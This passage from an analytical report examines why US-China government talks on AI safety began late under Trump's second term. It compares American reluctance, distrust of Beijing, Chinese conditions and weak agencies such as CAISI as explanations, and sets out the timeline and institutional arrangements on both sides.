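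Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff were reporting informally to a White House office in November. Critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think CAISI could gain prominence and money. The arrangement might narrow the gap between expertise and authority, because the testers would be closer to officials who can make commitments for the government. But foreign officials would have more reason to doubt test results that had passed through the White House.

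No law specifically establishes the task force or CAISI, so a later president could drop them as easily as this one dropped the Geneva channel. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, wants to make CAISI a permanent part of NIST by law.

### China's ministries and its missing evaluator

China has many agencies with a claim to AI policy. The Cyberspace Administration regulates online content and algorithms, the industry ministry handles technical standards, the National Development and Reform Commission plans investment in data centres and chips, and the science ministry funds research. The security ministries and the armed forces each have their own interest in what AI can do. The number of agencies involved was probably one reason Beijing took so long in the summer of 2026 to choose its delegates for the September talks.

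The division is partly deliberate, according to the Asia Society. Xi has spread responsibility for AI among several senior leaders so that none controls all of it. Cai Qi, his chief of staff, has influence over the internet regulator, and Ding Xuexiang oversees science and economic planning. Zhang Guoqing is responsible for industry, and He Lifeng for finance and trade talks with the United States. An agreement on frontier models could affect all four portfolios.

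China's foreign ministry can set out principles, but it lacks the rank, budget and technical knowledge to direct the agencies that manage AI. It depends heavily on outside experts, such as those at Tsinghua University. The commerce ministry has more leverage through export controls, though higher-ranking bodies can overrule it in sensitive cases.

China also has no single body that evaluates frontier risks and can act on its findings. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which China announced around the time of the Paris summit, is a network of existing institutes. It does not test models itself, although some of its members do. Shanghai AI Lab is the strongest example, but according to Triolo it has little power over companies. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist, which would make it an awkward partner for American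 officials.

China's government has more authority over AI releases than the American government does. Providers of generative AI services must register with the Cyberspace Administration, and developers of the underlying models must pass security assessments. This is close to the licensing that Trump's order rules out, and it gives Beijing a way to stop a dangerous release. But the regulator's main concern is information control, and its assessments were not designed to show whether a model can plan a cyberattack or evade human control. Beijing would need a better way to identify dangerous models.

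These differences make it hard to pair the two sides. CAISI is a government agency, so its natural counterpart would be another agency, but most of the relevant Chinese testers work at research institutes. The Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push Beijing to give a few of those institutes official standing.

### Why the Treasury and the trade negotiators took the lead

According to the Asia Society, Bessent leads for the United States because he has long been interested in AI and because Trump had put him in charge of the trade negotiations that led to the dialogue. The June order strengthened the Treasury's claim to lead by making it one of three departments leading the design of the testing framework and directing it to form a clearinghouse, through which AI companies and infrastructure operators would find software flaws and coordinate the fixes.

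The alternatives all had drawbacks. The State Department's arms control bureau deals with strategic risks from new technology, but an arms control approach is a poor fit for commercial products, and McGuire thinks it would make Beijing wary. Michael Kratsios and Jacob Helberg had the right portfolios, but they had mostly worked on promoting AI and securing its supply chains.

After Trump chose Bessent, Vice-Premier He Lifeng was the obvious Chinese counterpart because the two already negotiated over trade. Global Times reported that after the New York talks, China's Commerce Ministry promised to stay in close touch on follow-up work under the trade consultation mechanism.

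The trade channel gives AI officials access to both leaders. Bessent is close to Trump, and Vice-Premier He sits on the Politburo, the Communist Party's central leadership body. In November Bessent said the relationship between Trump and Xi defines US–China relations, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). If he is right, officials who can reach the two men will achieve more than experts without that access.

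The trade teams also have a regular schedule of meetings, which the Geneva dialogue lacked, and have had frequent summits to prepare. But frequent trade meetings do not guarantee time for AI, as the lack of any announced round of officials' talks in November suggests.

The main drawback of having the Treasury lead the talks is its lack of technical depth. It has not traditionally been an important agency for AI, and the Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to struggle to coordinate all the other agencies that want a role. None of the officials reporters named as attending the New York talks runs a body that tests models. Bessent could bring experts from CAISI, but he would first have to settle who represents the United States on testing after the June order.

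The arrangement also exposes the AI safety talks to trade disputes. About a week before Bessent set out his agenda for the dialogue in November, Greer pressed Vice-Premier He to keep China's commitments on farm purchases and rare earths, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026). China complained about American trade restrictions. The vice-premier also leads the Chinese side on AI, so a serious tariff dispute could take up his time or give Beijing a reason to cancel the talks.

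Officials already schedule trade measures around these meetings. The Business Times reported that in September the United States delayed announcing new tariffs until after the New York talks. The delay may have helped the discussion of AI, but Beijing could also postpone AI talks in response to a tariff. A separate technical group that met on its own schedule would be less exposed to this risk, though China's suspension of climate talks in 2022 showed that it would not be immune.

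### Whether leaders could simply build the agencies

One objection to this explanation is that governments create agencies when their leaders want them. The Trump administration expanded Pax Silica quickly, and it had the Board of Trade with China running within months of the May summit. The Geneva talks took place even though neither country had an ideal agency for them. CAISI was weak partly because the White House removed CAISI's head and stopped its publications, while OpenAI was asking for it to have more resources. On this view, the shortage resulted from Washington's lack of interest in AI safety.

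The Asia Society replies that leaders can create a channel quickly, but a lasting process needs people who can define risks, test models and carry out what negotiators agree. Governments took years to build comparable institutions for nuclear technology. The Asia Society expects the AI dialogue to take at least one to two years to produce even a loose set of technical exchanges and limited agreements. Events since May 2026 support this. Both leaders had endorsed a dialogue, but their officials took four months to meet and have not publicly settled who will staff the incident channel.

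The reply is strongest for the period after the two leaders agreed to talk. It does not show that a lack of agencies kept them from agreeing earlier, and the Asia Society does not claim it did. The objection is also right that some fixes are quick. Trump could appoint a permanent head of CAISI and let it publish again, and Beijing could name one institute to represent its testers. Bessent and Vice-Premier He could then keep the political lead while the people who run the tests compare their methods.

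## Which explanation fits the dates

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in New York 608 days into Trump's second term. The first 480 days, up to the end of the Beijing summit in May 2026, passed before he and Xi agreed to hold talks, and the other 128 passed afterward. American lack of interest best explains the first wait. The second probably came from slow preparation in both governments and the timing of Xi's visit to Washington, but the evidence for that is weaker.

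### What each explanation predicts

All four explanations predict that talks would come late. They differ on what had to change before talks could start.

| Explanation | Talks should start when | January 2025 to May 2026 | May to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American unwillingness | Washington becomes interested | Good fit: the leaders agreed within weeks of a change in Washington | Partial fit: Bessent wanted early talks, but other officials sent mixed signals |
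| Distrust of Beijing | China looks more reliable, or the danger outweighs the doubts | Partial fit: Washington sought talks while its complaints about China were growing | Poor fit: new American accusations did not stop the meeting |
| Chinese conditions | Washington eases its restrictions or offers equal terms | Poor fit: prominent Chinese figures were already asking for talks | Poor fit: Beijing met while the chip controls stayed in place |
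| Weak agencies | Both governments settle who is responsible | Poor fit: senior officials met often and could have added AI | Good fit for the slow preparation, though talks began before the agencies were settled |

Distrust is the hardest of these explanations to test. Someone who distrusts China can still favour talks once the danger is great enough, so the start of talks does not prove that distrust was unimportant earlier.

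### Before the leaders agreed

The Trump administration knew that it could continue Biden's dialogue. Jake Sullivan had urged the incoming team to do so, both privately and publicly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published two days before the inauguration, reported his view that Trump should work with Xi on a global framework for AI, as governments had done for nuclear weapons.

The administration showed little interest until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos. A Treasury official said on 24 April that AI would be on the summit agenda, and three weeks later the leaders had agreed to a dialogue. That is about as fast as one would expect if a lack of American interest had been holding up talks.

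Distrust of Beijing fits this period less well, because it was growing when Washington changed its mind. In the same month, a White House memo accused Chinese groups of copying American models on an industrial scale. Distrust may still have delayed talks by making Washington wait for a more serious danger than it would have required before talking to a friendlier government.

Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times just before the Beijing summit that US policymakers gave "almost no support" to formal talks with China on governing AI. He said this was because they saw a winner-takes-all race in which the United States had to speed up. He did not say that they expected Beijing to break its promises. This is one outside expert's reading, but it matches what Vance and Kratsios said in their speeches.

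Chinese conditions are also a weak explanation for the delay in these months. In January 2026 Zhao Hai called for the official dialogue to resume, and in February Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks, both before the Treasury official spoke. Reports of their remarks don't show either of them demanding relief on chips first.

However, neither of them spoke for the Chinese government, and both spoke about a year into Trump's term. The evidence for 2025 is little more than Xi's remark about "good prospects for cooperation". Sheehan's view, in ChinaTalk, was that the Americans were pushing the topic in May 2026. That is compatible with the Chinese appeals, since scholars can ask for talks in public while their government waits for the other side to propose them.

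Mythos also complicates the comparison because it alarmed both governments. Sullivan thought Beijing's sense of urgency had risen too. The May agreement alone therefore can't show which government had been holding out. The Chinese appeals of January and February, though unofficial, are better evidence because they came before Mythos.

The Trump administration does not appear to have proposed AI talks in 2025, so a Chinese refusal can't have been the immediate obstacle. Beijing might have refused a proposal that spring, when the two countries were in a trade war, but it had accepted Biden's, after some reluctance, while his administration was tightening the chip controls.

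A shortage of agencies explains even less of the delay during the first 16 months. Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, who eventually led the New York talks, were already meeting regularly. Their session in Madrid in September 2025 was due to be their fourth major meeting in person that year, according to Particle News' *US and China confirm Madrid talks on trade, TikTok and security*. The planned agenda included TikTok and money laundering as well as tariffs and export controls, so the talks were not limited to trade. They met again for two days in Paris in March 2026. The two governments could have added AI to any of these meetings, as they did in New York, without first creating an office for it, though the discussion might have been shallow.

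Scheduling accounts for a small part of the wait. The Beijing summit was originally scheduled for 31 March to 2 April, but The Standard's *Trump's Iran war duties, not China disputes, could delay Beijing summit* reported Bessent's warning that the war in Iran might keep Trump in Washington. Trump then asked for a delay of "a month or so", according to Razdan, Magnier and Sim (2026) in *What are the real reasons behind the change of date*. Analysts they consulted suspected that the war was not the only reason.

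The summit began 43 days late, so the postponement can explain at most about a tenth of the 480 days. The delay may even have helped, because Mythos had not yet alarmed American officials at the end of March. They would have had much less reason then to put AI on the agenda, and the leaders might have met without agreeing to a dialogue.

### Why the talks did not start in the summer

After the summit, Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks. They started about ten weeks after that period ended. No official appears to have explained the delay on the record, so the main evidence comes from anonymous sources.

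Several of these accounts cite Beijing's choice of delegates. In early May, before the summit, Washington was waiting for China to name someone to lead its side, according to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Liao Min, a vice finance minister, had been involved in the early discussions.

On 21 July, after Bessent's eight weeks had passed, Reuters reported that preparations were still "at an initial stage" (Chen, 2026, *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*).

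Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported on 4 September, 16 days before the talks, that Beijing had not yet decided who would lead its side. The vice-premier was the most likely choice, but Ding Xuexiang, who ranks above him, was also possible. The agenda was unsettled too.

American officials were not much clearer. A Treasury spokesperson told Chen that the two governments "may meet in October". A White House official said no AI meeting was planned for mid-September, according to GDN Online's *US and China gear up for AI safety talks*. The officials may have been hiding a plan that was not final, or the White House and the Treasury may not have agreed on one.

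Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported in May that Trump's officials were divided over how the federal government should respond to Mythos, and that preparations for the China summit left them little time to resolve their differences. The disagreement probably made the talks harder to prepare. Analysts told Chen that Beijing especially wanted to know how Washington would control the release of future frontier models. American officials could not have given a firm answer in June or July, because the White House did not declare its voluntary testing framework final until 3 August.

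These reports fit the argument that neither government had settled who was responsible for AI. Beijing formally announced the dialogue, and the Asia Society took the lack of a matching announcement from Washington as an early sign of this problem. Weak agencies may have slowed the preparations, but they did not prevent the meeting. On 20 September CAISI still had no permanent head, and Trump had not yet created the Super Intelligence Force.

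September may also have been a deliberate choice. According to Chen's sources, Chinese officials had repeatedly stressed the importance of the AI talks in preparatory meetings and saw them as a major result to present at the Washington summit. If that is right, a meeting a few days before Xi met Trump would have suited them better than one in June. Their reported interest in the talks also makes it less likely that Beijing was deliberately stalling.

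The trade negotiations may also have determined when the AI talks began. Bessent and Greer held a video call with Vice-Premier He in late July to prepare for Xi's visit, and Bessent used it to press Beijing on its existing commitments, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026). But when Bessent and He met in New York, they had not held face-to-face talks since shortly before the May summit, The Business Times reported. *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (Mueller, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying the officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing". The AI talks therefore began at the two men's next in-person meeting. The dialogue might have started sooner if Washington had assigned it to officials who weren't running a trade negotiation, though those officials would have had less access to the leaders.

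China's conditions explain the summer delay less well than they first appear to. In late August China Central Television, the state broadcaster, posted two principles for discussing AI with the United States: genuine security threats should be separated from ordinary technological competition, and Washington should show that any rules applied equally to American companies. The Center for American Progress writes that many observers took these as China's conditions for the talks.

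Neither principle was a demand for chips, and Jamieson Greer said export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI. Beijing also did not wait for Washington to satisfy the second principle. It sent its delegation to the New York meeting even though the American testing framework was still secret in September and US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation 12 days before the meeting.

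Washington had reportedly approved some H200 sales and held off on some new restrictions, but the chip controls remained in force. Beijing's objections seem to have affected what its officials said about AI more than whether they would meet.

American distrust did not stop the meeting either. According to Chen, Washington wanted to use the talks to raise its complaint about distillation, which a sceptic could have cited as a reason to stay away.

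The evidence of continuing American reluctance is better. On 8 September Bessent said the United States could not pause AI development "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress. Speaking at the Security Council two days before the White House announced the SI Dialogue, Kratsios also rejected global governance. The administration did not drop its objection to global governance to talk to Beijing, so the objection cannot have kept it away before.

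Trump remained doubtful after the agreement. On 26 September he told reporters that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News, and said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Bessent, by contrast, had argued that the American lead made it safe to talk. Trump's reluctance may help explain why the commitments in the September text are so limited. It is less convincing as the cause of the summer delay, because there are no reports that the White House blocked an earlier meeting.

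### Slow compared with what?

Trump's 20 months look long, but Biden took almost 40 months to hold his first formal AI talks with China.

| Interval | Biden | Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Inauguration to leaders' agreement | 1,029 days | 480 days |
| Leaders' agreement to first meeting of officials | 181 days | 128 days |
| Inauguration to first meeting of officials | 1,210 days | 608 days |

The first row gives the time from 20 January 2021 to the Woodside meeting, and from 20 January 2025 to the last day of the Beijing summit. By this measure, Trump was about twice as fast overall and somewhat faster after the leaders had agreed.

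The comparison is unfair to Biden because AI was far less capable when he took office in 2021, and few governments were worried about frontier models. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made such systems familiar to the public, on 30 November 2022, and Biden's officials met their Chinese counterparts 531 days later. AI was already an established diplomatic subject when Trump took office, and his officials did not meet their Chinese counterparts until 608 days after that.

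Trump also inherited a channel for talks, since officials had met once, in Geneva, and the two governments had agreed in August 2024 to meet again. If they had needed six months to prepare, as they did before Geneva, the second round would have taken place around the end of February 2025. The New York talks took place almost 19 months after that. His administration was very slow by this measure, which is probably the fairest one because it compares the administration's timing with a plan that already existed.

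The 128 days after the summit are much less unusual. The two leaders also chartered the Board of Trade there, according to The Korea Times, and it first met 182 days later. It took that long even though both leaders wanted the board and both governments have plenty of trade officials, who had been negotiating all year. Bessent's forecast made the AI talks look late because he expected officials to prepare at least three times as fast as Biden's had.

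So far this section has counted New York as the first meeting. If only a meeting devoted to AI counts, as Geneva was, the Trump administration had still not held one by 5 December 2026. Trump had then been in office for 684 days, and 204 days had passed since the Beijing summit, longer than the wait between Woodside and Geneva. By this stricter definition, the failure to hold separate talks after May explains more of the delay, and so does the shortage of people to run them.

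### Evidence that would decide between them

The dates are more useful for ruling out Chinese conditions and weak agencies as explanations for the first 16 months than for distinguishing American unwillingness from distrust of Beijing. An administration that doesn't care about AI safety and one that cares but thinks talks with China are useless would both decline to meet.

Internal American records from early 2025 could help distinguish between these explanations. Someone on the National Security Council presumably had to decide what to do about the second round that Biden's team had agreed to. A memo arguing that safety talks would slow American companies would support the first explanation, and one arguing that China would use them to get chips would support the second. There may also be no memo because the officials who knew about the dialogue had left, which would suggest that the shortage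 of agencies mattered more than it now seems.

The notes from Bessent's meetings with He in 2025 would be just as useful. If Chinese officials asked in Madrid to resume the AI dialogue and got no answer, Washington was clearly responsible for the delay. If the Americans raised it and the Chinese replied that chips had to come first, much of the argument here would be wrong. For the summer of 2026, the important records are Chinese, and they might show whether Beijing was choosing between ministries, waiting for the Washington summit or holding out for something. Interviews and memoirs will probably appear before any of these documents do.

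A second case would also help, especially one where only one suspected cause changed. For example, if both governments named permanent technical teams and still did not meet, the lack of them could not have been the main obstacle. If Beijing cancelled a scheduled AI meeting after new chip restrictions and restored it when Washington withdrew them, Chinese conditions would look much more important.

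November 2026 was nearly such a test. Bessent had said that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI dangers and how to communicate about incidents, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Washington tightened the chip controls on 16 November. Neither government has said whether the officials' meeting took place or was cancelled, and neither has linked it to chips. A published date for the next round would make it easier to tell a refusal from a delay.
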